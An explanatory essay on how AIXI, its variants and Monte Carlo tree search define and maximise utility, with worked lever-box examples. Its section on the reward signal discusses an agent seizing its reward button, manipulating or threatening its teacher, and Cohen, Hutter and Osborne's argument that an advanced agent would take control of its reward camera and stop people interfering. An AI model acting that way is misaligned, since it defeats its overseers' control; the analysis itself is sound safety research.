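# What utility means for agents that plan by prediction: AIXI and Monte Carlo tree search

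## How an agent can choose actions by predicting its inputs

An agent is a system that receives inputs from an environment and sends outputs back to it. Some agents choose their outputs by predicting which inputs are likely to follow each possible course of action, scoring those predictions, and taking the action with the best score. The two standard examples are AIXI and Monte Carlo tree search. AIXI is a mathematical ideal. Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but acknowledges that no computer can run it. Monte Carlo tree search is a practical method that explores possible futures by random sampling, and many programs that play Go and other games use it. Researchers describe both as maximising expected utility, a phrase from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. The framework is fairly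 standard, but what "utility" refers to is less settled.

### Actions, percepts and the model

At each time step, the agent takes an action and its environment sends back a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. Hutter splits the percept into an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes the reward optional, so that agents can have goals other than collecting it. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

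For example, an agent might face a box with two levers. At each step the agent pulls one lever, and the box gives a reward between 0 and 1. The box displays nothing else, so the reward is the whole percept. After two pulls, the history might be "left, 0.2, left, 0.2".

To plan, the agent needs a model, meaning anything that gives it probabilities for future percepts, given the history and a plan of action. Suppose its model consists of two hypotheses about the box, each with fixed payments:

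| | H1 (probability 0.8) | H2 (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever pays | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right lever pays | 0 | 1 |

These probabilities describe the agent's information, since the box is one kind or the other and does not behave randomly. Hutter allows a probabilistic environment to represent either a random world or our incomplete knowledge of a world that isn't random, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Mixing the hypotheses gives a single forecast for each lever. The left lever yields 0.2 with probability 0.8, the right lever yields 1 with probability 0.2, and each otherwise yields nothing. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which describes an approximate version of AIXI that can be run, includes the general result that a weighted mixture of environment models is itself an environment model. A planner can therefore use the mixture wherever it could use a single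 hypothesis.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. One policy is "always pull left". Another is "pull right once, keep pulling right if that gives a reward, and otherwise switch to left", which chooses actions based on the history.

An agent can also choose actions without such a model. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIQI, an agent that predicts its total future reward for each available action without simulating the environment. They point out that earlier agents with comparable proofs of optimality, including AIXI, all use an explicit model.

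### Reward, utility and value

People often use these three words interchangeably. In the lever box they come apart quickly.

A reward is a number the agent receives as part of its percept. If the agent pulls left and the box returns 0.2, the reward is 0.2, regardless of what the agent predicted.

A utility function assigns a number to a complete outcome, such as a whole run of ten pulls. Hutter defines utility as the sum of future rewards, so for his agent the utility of the run is the total payout. A designer could instead assign 1 to any run in which the box pays something and 0 to any other run. On a single pull, an agent with this second utility function does better with the left lever, which pays something with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the right. An agent with the same levers, percepts and model that counts the total payout does better with the right lever, as the next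 calculation shows.

Value is the expected utility, or expected total reward, from some point on under a given policy. "Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight. For one pull, counting payout:

- left: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16
- right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

The agent calculates the value 0.16, which no box ever yields. The figure depends on the model and the policy as well as on the utility function.

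The classic reason for using an average rather than some other summary of the possible outcomes is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities for each prize. The theorem assumes that an agent can compare every pair of lotteries and that its preferences never form a cycle. It also assumes that for any best, middle and worst prize, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, and that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never changes which is preferred. Under these assumptions, there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which means that one may only multiply it by a positive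 number and add a constant. The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The worst payment, 0, is given a utility of 0, and the best payment, 1, a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a sure 0.2 and a 20 per cent chance of the full payment, its utility for the small payment is 0.2, and it pulls right. If it is indifferent at 30 per cent instead, the utility is 0.3, the average for left rises to 0.24, and it pulls left. Both agents rank the three payments in the same order, so the order alone does not determine what to do.

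The theorem does not specify what the outcomes are or where the preferences come from, and it does not establish that the agent contains a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports an objection from several philosophers: an observer may be able to represent someone by a probability function and a utility function even though the person has neither, and the same person also fits other representations in which they do not maximise expected utility. So one can derive what the agent should prefer from a utility function, or derive the function from the agent's preferences. Starting from the function seems natural for a program that explicitly computes a score, but an observer who knows a system only by its behaviour may have to start from the preferences.

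### Looking more than one step ahead

An agent that considers only its next reward can do badly. Hutter gives the example of an agent that plays a sequence of chess games and receives a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins. If it maximised only its next reward, it would be a terrible chess player. Hutter adds that finer rewards, such as a count of the pieces on the board, would not fix this if the agent still looked only one move ahead. The number of steps over which an agent adds up rewards is its horizon.

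When the interaction has no fixed end, an undiscounted sum of rewards may grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting. The agent picks a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ to the power k. Kim and Lee also multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, so that it stays between 0 and 1 if each reward does. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which all remaining rewards together can add no more than a chosen tolerance to the sum. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, the effective horizon is 29 steps.

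An agent that plans over several steps has to account for seeing the early percepts before it chooses the later actions. Suppose the agent pulls the levers of the lever box twice, without discounting. The first payment reveals which hypothesis is true. If the agent starts with right, then with probability 0.2 the box pays 1 and the agent pulls right again, for a total of 2; with probability 0.8 the box pays nothing and the agent switches to left, for a total of 0.2. The average is 0.56. Starting with left gives an average of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. If the agent had to commit to both pulls in advance, its best plan would be right twice, for an average of 0.40, so choosing the second action after seeing the first percept adds 0.16.

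Expectimax is the planning procedure that takes this into account. It builds a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's replies, and it works backwards from the end. Where the environment replies, it averages over percepts; where the agent chooses, it takes the best action. In a formula, the value of a history h under the best policy is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [ r(e) + V(hae) ]

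where a runs over the actions, e over the possible percepts, r(e) is the reward in e, hae is the history with a and e added to it, and V is zero once the horizon is over. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains the alternation in the same way: averaging and maximising have to happen in chronological order, much as a chess program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's. The trouble is the size of the tree. With two levers and three possible payments each step multiplies the number of paths by six, and ten steps already give about 60 million.

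### The likeliest future and the average over futures

"The agent predicts what will happen and picks the action that leads to the best result" could describe either of two rules.

Under one reading, the agent finds the most probable hypothesis and plans as if it were true. In the lever box, that hypothesis is H1, under which left gives a reward of 0.2 and right gives nothing, so the agent pulls left. Under the other reading, the agent averages over both hypotheses and pulls right, because the expected reward is 0.20 for right and 0.16 for left. With these rewards, the two readings lead to different actions whenever the probability of H1 is between one half and five sixths. Even if the reward for pulling right under H2 were 1,000 instead of 1, the agent that plans on the most probable hypothesis would still pull left, because it ignores the rewards under H2.

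Everyday choices can have the same structure. In one version of the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 4 in either weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 2 in the rain and 8 on a dry day. Leaving it at home has the higher average utility, 4.4 against 4, even though rain is more likely and the umbrella is the better choice in rain.

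Averaging can even select an action that is not the best under any hypothesis. If the box also had a middle lever that paid 0.15 under H1 and 0.5 under H2, left would pay more under H1 and right would pay more under H2, but the middle lever would have the highest average, 0.22. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) contains a formal version for agents without memory. The best policy in one candidate world is always to make one kind of switch, and in the other it is always to make a different switch. Either policy loses reward on average across the two worlds, so it is better to stay put, which earns zero. A procedure that first works out the best policy for each world and then picks only among those policies' actions could not choose to stay put.

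Some planners assume that the likeliest outcome will happen. *POrTAL* (2025) describes one of them, FF-Replan, which typically replaces each uncertain outcome with its most probable version, computes the shortest plan, follows it until something goes wrong, and then plans again. A robot that uses it to look for a cup will generally go straight to the desk, where the cup probably is, and double back if the desk is empty, although it would be better to glance at the kitchen table on the way. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) reports that FF-Replan did significantly worse than planners that reason over the probabilities, including UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Much of its poor performance came from plans that exploited *improbable* outcomes, so the result is not a clean test of the likeliest-outcome rule. But restricting the planner to the most probable outcomes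 did not fix the problem, partly because what a person would regard as a single expected outcome may split into several variants, each with a low probability, that differ only in details irrelevant to the task. The same can happen in the lever box example. Suppose H1 comes in five equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of the box's wiring. Each now has probability 0.16, so H2 becomes the most probable hypothesis at 0.2, and the agent that plans on the likeliest hypothesis switches to the right lever, even though the averages have not changed.

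A similar gap exists in prediction without actions. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* compares forecasts from the single best-supported model with those from a weighted mixture. Both converge to the truth with probability one, but the single model's forecasts do so at an exponentially worse rate.

Pulling the left lever can still be rational. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that what an agent needs to know depends on its objective. An agent that maximises average utility needs the full probability distribution over the possible states of the world. A risk-averse agent maximises the utility it can guarantee with a given probability, say 80 per cent. It needs only a suitable set of states that contains the true one with that probability, and it plans for the worst case within the set. In the lever box, a set containing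 only H1 is enough for an 80 per cent guarantee, so the agent pulls left. A 90 per cent guarantee requires the set to include H2 as well. Either lever might then pay nothing, so the agent is indifferent between them.

AIXI aims to maximise expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, in which simpler ones get more weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents it as a special case of the policy that maximises expected discounted reward under such a mixture. Monte Carlo tree search also aims to maximise an average when the environment involves chance. It samples futures from the model according to their probability, so their mean score approximates the expectation that expectimax would compute in full.

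In the lever box, the number being averaged was the payment, which the box delivered. Hutter intends his agent to get its reward from the environment too, because humans will eventually be part of that environment and want to use the reward to dictate what counts as good. Wyeth and Hutter observe that one could replace the discounted sum of rewards with another utility function, and that for safety one might want a function the user can specify. For any agent that maximises predicted utility, we therefore have to say what that utility is a function of and who supplies it. It could be a function of the payments, the whole record of pulls and payments, or the inside of the box, which the agent never sees and can only model. It could come from the environment, a designer, a learning process, or an observer who infers it from the agent's behaviour.

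## AIXI and the view that utility is predicted reward

In the lever box, the two hypotheses had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and nothing explained why. AIXI includes a rule for setting such numbers, and the rule and the planner together fit into one equation. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Hutter gives the action at step k as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) }

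where q runs over the programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and the brackets after each max and Σ name what it runs over.

### The equation from the inside out

U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a possible environment that takes a list of actions and prints a list of percepts. The condition on q keeps only the programs that print one particular list. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that contradict the percepts it has already received. These programs stay excluded because every list starts with those percepts.

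Each remaining program has a weight of 2 to the minus its length. A ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, which is the chance of producing it with ten coin flips, and every extra bit halves the weight. The universal mixture's probability for a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. The equation omits rescaling the weights after each percept, since that would multiply every action's score by the same number. Random environments need no special treatment, because each one is a mixture of deterministic environments.

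The bracketed sum rₖ + … + rₘ is the utility, the only part of the equation that expresses a goal. Its terms come from the same program output as the observations, so AIXI predicts a reward the same way it predicts a camera image.

The alternating sums and maxima are the expectimax procedure, extended to the end of the agent's life. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan, receives a percept, and then repeats the whole calculation.

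This version of the lever box has two programs and a lifetime of two pulls. The left lever now gives the same reward under both programs.

| | Program A (10 bits) | Program B (12 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4/4096 | 1/4096 |
| Left lever pays | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right lever pays | 0 | 1 |

Program A is two bits shorter than B, so it gets four times the weight, and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent pulls right, the payment eliminates one of the two programs, and the average total is 0.56, as in the earlier two-pull calculation. If the agent pulls left, it gets 0.2 and learns nothing, and its best second pull is worth another 0.2. That total is only 0.40, so AIXI pulls right.

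Now let B be 14 bits long. A then has 16 times B's weight, pulling right is worth only about 0.31, and the agent pulls left. It gets a reward of 0.2, as both programs predicted, so the weights don't change and it pulls left again. If B is the true program, the agent never finds out. A longer lifetime makes the experiment more attractive, because the agent has more time to use the result. In this box, with B longer than A by d bits, the agent tries the right lever exactly when 2^d is less than 4m, so doubling the lifetime m lets B be one bit longer.

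### What AIXI is optimal for

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. This is true almost by definition, since AIXI is the policy that maximises this average. Another agent may well do better in an individual environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI gets the top score.

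The weak point of AIXI is its prior, which depends on the lengths of programs. Those lengths depend on the machine U, or programming language, even though Hutter describes AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters. In the example, the agent tries the right lever, but it would never do so if the language needed 14 bits for program B instead of 12.

The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that prior.

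In their main construction, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as "always pull left", and build a prior that makes AIXI follow it. They call this a dogmatic prior. They start with an ordinary universal mixture and add an environment that behaves exactly like that mixture as long as the agent pulls left, but gives zero reward forever once the agent pulls right. This punishing environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture gets a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The combination is still a universal mixture because it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent pulls left, both components make the same forecasts, so no percept changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns punishment a probability of 10/11. If full reward forever has a value of 1, pulling right is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so an agent that expects 0.2 from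 pulling left will never pull right.

By one measure, the machine behind this prior is not very strange, since with ε = 0.1 it can run any program for the ordinary machine with at most four extra bits. An attempt to define a "natural" machine to use instead, based on how easily machines simulate each other, failed, and requiring short translations to some reference machine only raises the question of which reference machine to choose. Shrinking the class of environments so that it no longer contains the mixture doesn't help either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows this by giving each environment a second version, with more prior weight, that punishes any departure from the policy.

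Leike and Hutter's results severely weaken the claims that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI built on one universal mixture can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured by another. Conversely, any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores close to the highest possible intelligence under some universal mixture. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any rival there is a computable environment that gives full reward after the policy's action and none after the rival's.

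AIXI still learns about the part of the world it sees, because its forecast of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. Extra exploration can also overcome the prior's bias. An agent called BayesExp explores in this way and eventually performs optimally on average over time, but it has to take actions that it expects to lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. Leike and Hutter seem right to conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues concede that this choice may matter in practice, and suggest training predictors on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

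A dogmatic AIXI and a sensible one differ in their models, but their equations contain the same sum of rewards. Two agents can therefore maximise the same utility and behave in opposite ways, which complicates the later question of whether AIXI "has" a utility function that an observer could identify.

### Agents that predict something else

AIXI forecasts percepts and gets its actions by planning. Two later agents keep reward as the goal but forecast something different.

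*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own actions. It has a mixture over environments, which it updates on the percepts it receives, and a second mixture over policies, which it updates on the actions it takes. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards act as the policy mixture predicts. This replaces every maximum in AIXI's equation except the first with an average over the predicted actions.

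In the two-pull example, suppose B has its original 12 bits and the agent predicts that its second pull is equally likely to be left or right, whatever happens on the first. Both levers now score 0.40. AIXI scored the right lever at 0.56 because it expected to use what the first pull revealed. An agent that does not expect to use that information assigns no value to acquiring it. Self-AIXI has to learn from its own record that it responds to evidence.

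Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, provided that its behaviour is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that its shortfall from the best possible value is not much larger after the worst action it could take than along the path it actually follows. They conjecture that this condition holds outside exotic cases, but Kim and Lee regard the assumption as unjustified. Kim and Lee instead make the agent act at random at a small fixed rate, which removes the need for the assumption but weakens the guarantee to performance within some margin ε of optimal. In Catt and colleagues' experiments with computable approximations, the self-predicting agent beat the planning agent in three environments and tied with it in two.

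Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no environment model. It forecasts the return, meaning the discounted reward over the next H steps, and takes the action with the highest forecast, except for a small share of actions chosen at random. The return for an action is known only after those H steps, so AIQI trains on past returns spaced at least H steps apart, with a separate predictor for each possible offset.

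AIQI's guarantee is in one respect stronger than any that AIXI can offer. In the long run, AIQI's value stays within ε of the best possible value in the true environment, where ε can be as small as one likes. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee this for ε below 1/4. The proof assumes that at least one of AIQI's candidate predictors is right about the returns AIQI will get. This requirement is circular, because those returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the predictors, but a known mathematical construction satisfies it. AIQI is also weaker than AIXI when it learns from a record of another agent's behaviour. It then forecasts the returns that follow from that agent's habits and may never find the optimal policy, even in cases where AIXI would.

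AIXI predicts histories and calculates utility from them, so a designer can replace the bracketed sum of rewards with another utility function and leave the rest of the equation unchanged. AIQI predicts returns directly and has no predicted history to which a new function could apply. The designer would have to recalculate all the past returns under the new function and let the agent learn to predict those.

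### The case for reward as utility

One reason to count a sum of rewards as utility is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

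They start with preferences between probability distributions over histories. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility u(h) for each history h, and a suitable reward follows immediately. For each new step t, pay the agent the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(ht) − u(h)

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms in these rewards cancel, so the rewards sum to the utility of the complete history minus a constant. For example, a designer who wants the agent to pull two different levers can give a reward of 0 for the first pull and 1 for then pulling a different lever. Since AIXI has a fixed lifetime, the designer can add a constant to every reward and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which histories are better.

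This is a strong argument. It means that AIXI loses no generality by summing rewards in its bracket, because a reward signal can convey any goal that an expected-utility maximiser could have over histories. Rewards also have a practical advantage because, as Hutter points out, nobody knows the utility function in advance outside special cases. People who cannot write down what makes a room tidy can still look at a room and send a number, and the agent can add up those numbers whichever programs remain in its mixture.

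Reinforcement learning usually asks for more than this. It wants a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action and not on the rest of the history. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Write t·A for the prospect A with the step t put in front of it. The axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all prospects A and B,

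u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

They state it as indifference between two gambles, so that it makes sense before any utilities are defined. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but cannot reverse it. All five axioms hold exactly when the utility has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h). If γ is the same for every step and less than 1, this is the usual discounted sum.

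If the designer gives a utility of 1 to any run in which the lever box pays something, and 0 to any other run, these utilities satisfy the axiom. A step that pays gets a reward of 1 and a γ of 0, so later rewards don't count, and a step that doesn't pay gets a reward of 0 and a γ of 1. No constant discount factor could represent these utilities.

A designer who wants an agent to pull two different levers, in either order, cannot express that goal with a reward that depends only on the current pull. After the agent pulls left, pulling right needs the higher reward, but after it pulls right, pulling left does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks in finite environments that no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task is one of them.

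Neither the fifth axiom nor these counterexamples apply to AIXI. The Markov setting assumes that an environment has states and that the latest one contains everything the reward may depend on. AIXI's only states are complete histories, and a program q can print a reward that depends on everything since the first step. It can store the first pull and base the reward for the second on it. Without the fifth axiom, however, AIXI's discount factor no longer follows from the axioms. The other four do not determine how the difference between two futures shrinks with delay, so the designer must also choose the discount or the lifetime m. Calculating history-based rewards also requires a complete memory, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to do it.

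Some preferences cannot be represented by expected reward, even when reward can depend on the full history. Suppose a designer wants the highest payout subject to a limit on average damage. The designer prefers a modest gamble within the limit to a lucrative one outside it. Mixing both gambles with the same harmless outcome may bring both within the limit, and the designer then prefers the lucrative one. The independence axiom forbids that reversal. Someone who would not accept any probability of an injury for any gain in speed violates the continuity axiom. These preferences are a problem for any form of expected utility, not specifically for reward.

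### The signal and what it reports

The main objection is that the agent values the reward signal rather than what the signal was meant to measure. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists, but if the goal belongs to a designer, that function depends on what the designer observes, and the agent receives only the resulting number. Their theorem does not guarantee that the number will keep tracking the designer's preferences once the agent can influence how it is produced.

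In AIXI's equation, the reward r is a symbol that a program modelling the environment outputs. Suppose a teacher presses a button to reward a robot for tidying a room. Two programs may have output exactly the same rewards so far, even though one bases the reward on the room and the other on the button. If the button program has enough weight, plans in which the robot presses the button itself score very well, and the equation has no term for the room that could lower their score.

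Hutter was aware of this. Discussing a robot with AIXI as its brain, he says it might manipulate or threaten its teacher. He thinks it would probably not hack its own reward system, which he compares to taking drugs, because it would then die and receive little long-term reward. This argument holds only if the hack shortens the agent's life, so it does not cover a secure device that keeps delivering reward. The delusion box, a thought experiment about an agent that can set its own observations, removes that drawback entirely.

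A defender of the view can accept all this and reply that utility simply is total reward, so the robot that seizes the button has maximised utility and the mistake was the designer's. That seems strictly correct as a description of AIXI. But the defender then gives up much of what made reward attractive, which was that people could use it to convey goals they cannot write down.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, turn the objection into an argument with explicit premises. They imagine a box that displays a number reporting how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's data fit two hypotheses: the reward is what the box displays, or the reward is what the camera reads. The agent can find out which is true by holding a card with a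 high number in front of the camera. If the camera hypothesis wins, the agent has a reason to take control of the camera and to keep people from interfering. The argument needs six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human, so it considers the camera hypothesis. This is true of AIXI, whose mixture contains every program, but a weaker learner might never think of it.
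2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them. AIXI does so relative to its prior. AIQI does not weigh up experiments and just acts at random now and then, though it could still come across the card by accident.
3. The agent has no large prior bias towards the display hypothesis. One can deny this, since a dogmatic prior shows that a bias can last forever. But a dogmatic prior blocks every departure from a fixed policy, useful ones included, and a milder bias may not be enough. If the stakes were those of the lever example, making the camera program 20 bits longer would prevent the test only for lifetimes of up to about 260,000 steps.
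4. The test costs little under either hypothesis. A designer could try to make tampering expensive, for instance by shutting the agent down at the first attempt, but the agent would have to expect this before it ever tried.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions and no theoretical argument rules out an intervention, some intervention is probably possible. This fails for a program whose only outputs are legal chess moves on an isolated computer. It is much harder to deny for a robot or for an agent with access to the internet.
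6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents in any contest it is possible to win, so people who try to stop it will probably fail. This depends on how large the gap in ability is, and one can deny it for any agent that its operators can still outwit.

The bias in premise 3 and the range of actions in premise 5 look like the most promising points to challenge, because a designer has some control over both. One can also reject Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's starting point, that the agent plans under uncertainty towards a goal it infers from its data. AIXI does this by definition. A system merely trained with rewards may not predict its reward at all when it acts, and then the argument does not apply to it as it stands.

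## Monte Carlo tree search and where its utility enters

Replacing AIXI's mixture of all programs with a simpler model would solve only part of the problem, because the expectimax tree would still be too large to search in full. Monte Carlo tree search explores only a tiny fraction of that tree. It needs a simulator, which takes a situation and an action and samples the next percept from the model's probabilities. The search spends most of its simulations on the actions that have done well so far.

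### One simulation

The program keeps a tree in memory, with the current situation at the root. Below the root, the agent's actions alternate with the environment's replies, as in expectimax, but the tree contains only replies that the simulator has actually produced. Every node stores a visit count and the average return, meaning the average total reward from that node onwards. Each simulation has four steps:

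1. Selection: the program walks down from the root, choosing actions by a rule and drawing replies from the simulator, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new node there.
3. Simulation: it samples a rollout from the new node to the horizon, choosing actions with some cheap policy, often at random.
4. Backup: it updates the count and the average of every node on the path with the return that followed.

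When time runs out, the program takes the action at the root with the highest average.

Much depends on the selection rule. Always choosing the highest average lets one unlucky early result rule out a good action, while trying all actions equally often wastes simulations on bad ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took their solution from the bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Their algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), treats every node as a separate bandit problem and picks the action with the highest value of

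mean return + C · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant.

For example, suppose a node has 10 visits and C = 1. The search has tried action A 7 times, with a mean return of 0.6, and action B 3 times, with a mean of 0.5. A scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38, so the search tries B. If this simulation returns 1, B's mean rises to 0.625. B then scores 1.40 against 1.19 for A, and the search tries B again. If the simulation returns 0 instead, B's mean drops to 0.375 and its score to 1.15, and the search goes back to A.

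No return in this example can exceed 1, so the score of 1.38 is not a forecast. The bonus only directs the search, and the program does not use it when it finally chooses an action.

### How far the convergence result goes

Kocsis and Szepesvári state that for a finite horizon, with the bonus scaled to the depth of the tree, the error in the root's average shrinks like (log n)/n as the number of simulations n grows, and the probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero. Their argument starts with the lowest decisions in the tree, which are ordinary bandit problems, so the search settles on the best actions there. The returns passed up to the next level then settle too, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

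Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that this proof is incomplete, because one step assumes a kind of independence that returns in a search tree don't have. They proved convergence for a variant of UCT whose bonus grows with the fourth root of N instead of the square root of log N.

Convergence can also take too long to be practical. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) considers a chain of 25 two-way choices with the highest reward at the far end. One of the variants it analyses needs at least 2^1024 simulations to reach that reward once, while breadth-first search would need about 34 million steps. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for an agent that has to decide as it goes along. One reason to take this seriously is that the bandit rule was designed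 for a gambler who loses money on bad pulls, whereas a bad simulated action uses only computing time.

In practice the method often does much better than the worst case. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees, including trees with two possible moves per turn and a depth of twenty. The number of simulations it needed to find the right move grew roughly with the square root of the tree's size, about the same rate as for alpha-beta search, the classical method in chess programs.

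### The score, the discount, the stand-in and the average

Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode calculates the return in a single line, as the reward for the current step plus the discount factor γ times the return from the next state. If the simulation stops early, an evaluation function estimates the remaining return. A designer can therefore change what the search maximises by changing the reward, the discount factor, the evaluation function, or the way the search combines returns into one number.

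Board games usually give a reward only at the end, typically 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's random games, each move has a hidden value and the sign of the total decides the winner. Totals of 1 and 500 both count as wins, so the search backs up the same reward for each. Because the tree doesn't record the size of a win, the search can't favor moves that lead to larger ones.

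Whether a program maximizes its chance of winning or its expected margin affects which moves it plays. Suppose a quiet move in a game of Go wins by half a point with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by half a point. A bold move wins by 30 points with probability 0.85 and otherwise loses by 5. A program that maximizes its chance of winning scores the moves at 0.95 and 0.85, so it plays the quiet one. If it maximizes its expected margin instead, it scores them at 0.45 and 24.75 and plays the bold one. A spectator who assumes that a strong player wants a large lead might think the quiet move is a mistake.

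The discount can also reverse a choice. With γ = 0.9, a certain win in twenty moves is worth 0.12, while a 20 per cent chance of a win in two moves is worth 0.16. The search will choose the gamble even if the programmer added the discount only for convenience.

A search that stops before the end of the game needs an estimate of the rewards it has not simulated. Kocsis and Szepesvári's second test was a sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a grid in changing winds. They made estimates of known quality by calculating the true value of every state and then changing each value at random by up to 10 per cent. If the search depth is fixed, more simulations do not fully remove such errors. Shah and colleagues show that if the values at the leaves are wrong by at most ε, the sampling noise disappears with more simulations, but an error of up to δε can remain at the root, where δ is less than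 1 and depends on the depth. Errors from rollouts that continue to the horizon need not persist, because the growing tree eventually replaces the rollouts. Until then, a random rollout estimates how good a position is for someone who plays at random from that point.

A node's average estimates expected utility over the environment's replies, but it also includes the agent's own trial actions. In the example above, the node's overall average was 0.57 before the eleventh visit, whereas expectimax would have passed 0.6, the mean of the better action, up the tree. This gap closes as the search concentrates on the best action. Passing the highest mean up from the start can mislead the search, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be one that is high by chance. In the random games, a version of plain Monte Carlo search that passed the best value up the tree chose wrong moves more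 often than one that averaged, although the best-value version would have converged eventually.

Taking the mean over the environment's replies also makes the search indifferent to risk. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the mean with

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βz)]

where z is the total cost of a plan, E is the average over outcomes, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. Suppose one route always costs 5, while another costs nothing with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The second route has the lower average, 4, so an ordinary search takes it. With β = 0.1 its score is about 5.23, and the search takes the safe route.

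This is still a form of expected utility, because ranking plans by this measure gives the same order as ranking them by the average of −exp(βz), which is a different utility function of the total cost. However, the bound that Santos and colleagues prove on the speed of convergence gets exponentially worse as β grows.

### An opponent is not a random environment

Suppose a chess move allows ten replies, nine that lose for the opponent and one that wins. If the environment picks replies at random, the move is worth 0.9. Against an opponent who finds the winning reply, it is worth 0. The Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* page describes this gap as a flaw of simple Monte Carlo search, which may favour a losing move because most replies to it are harmless.

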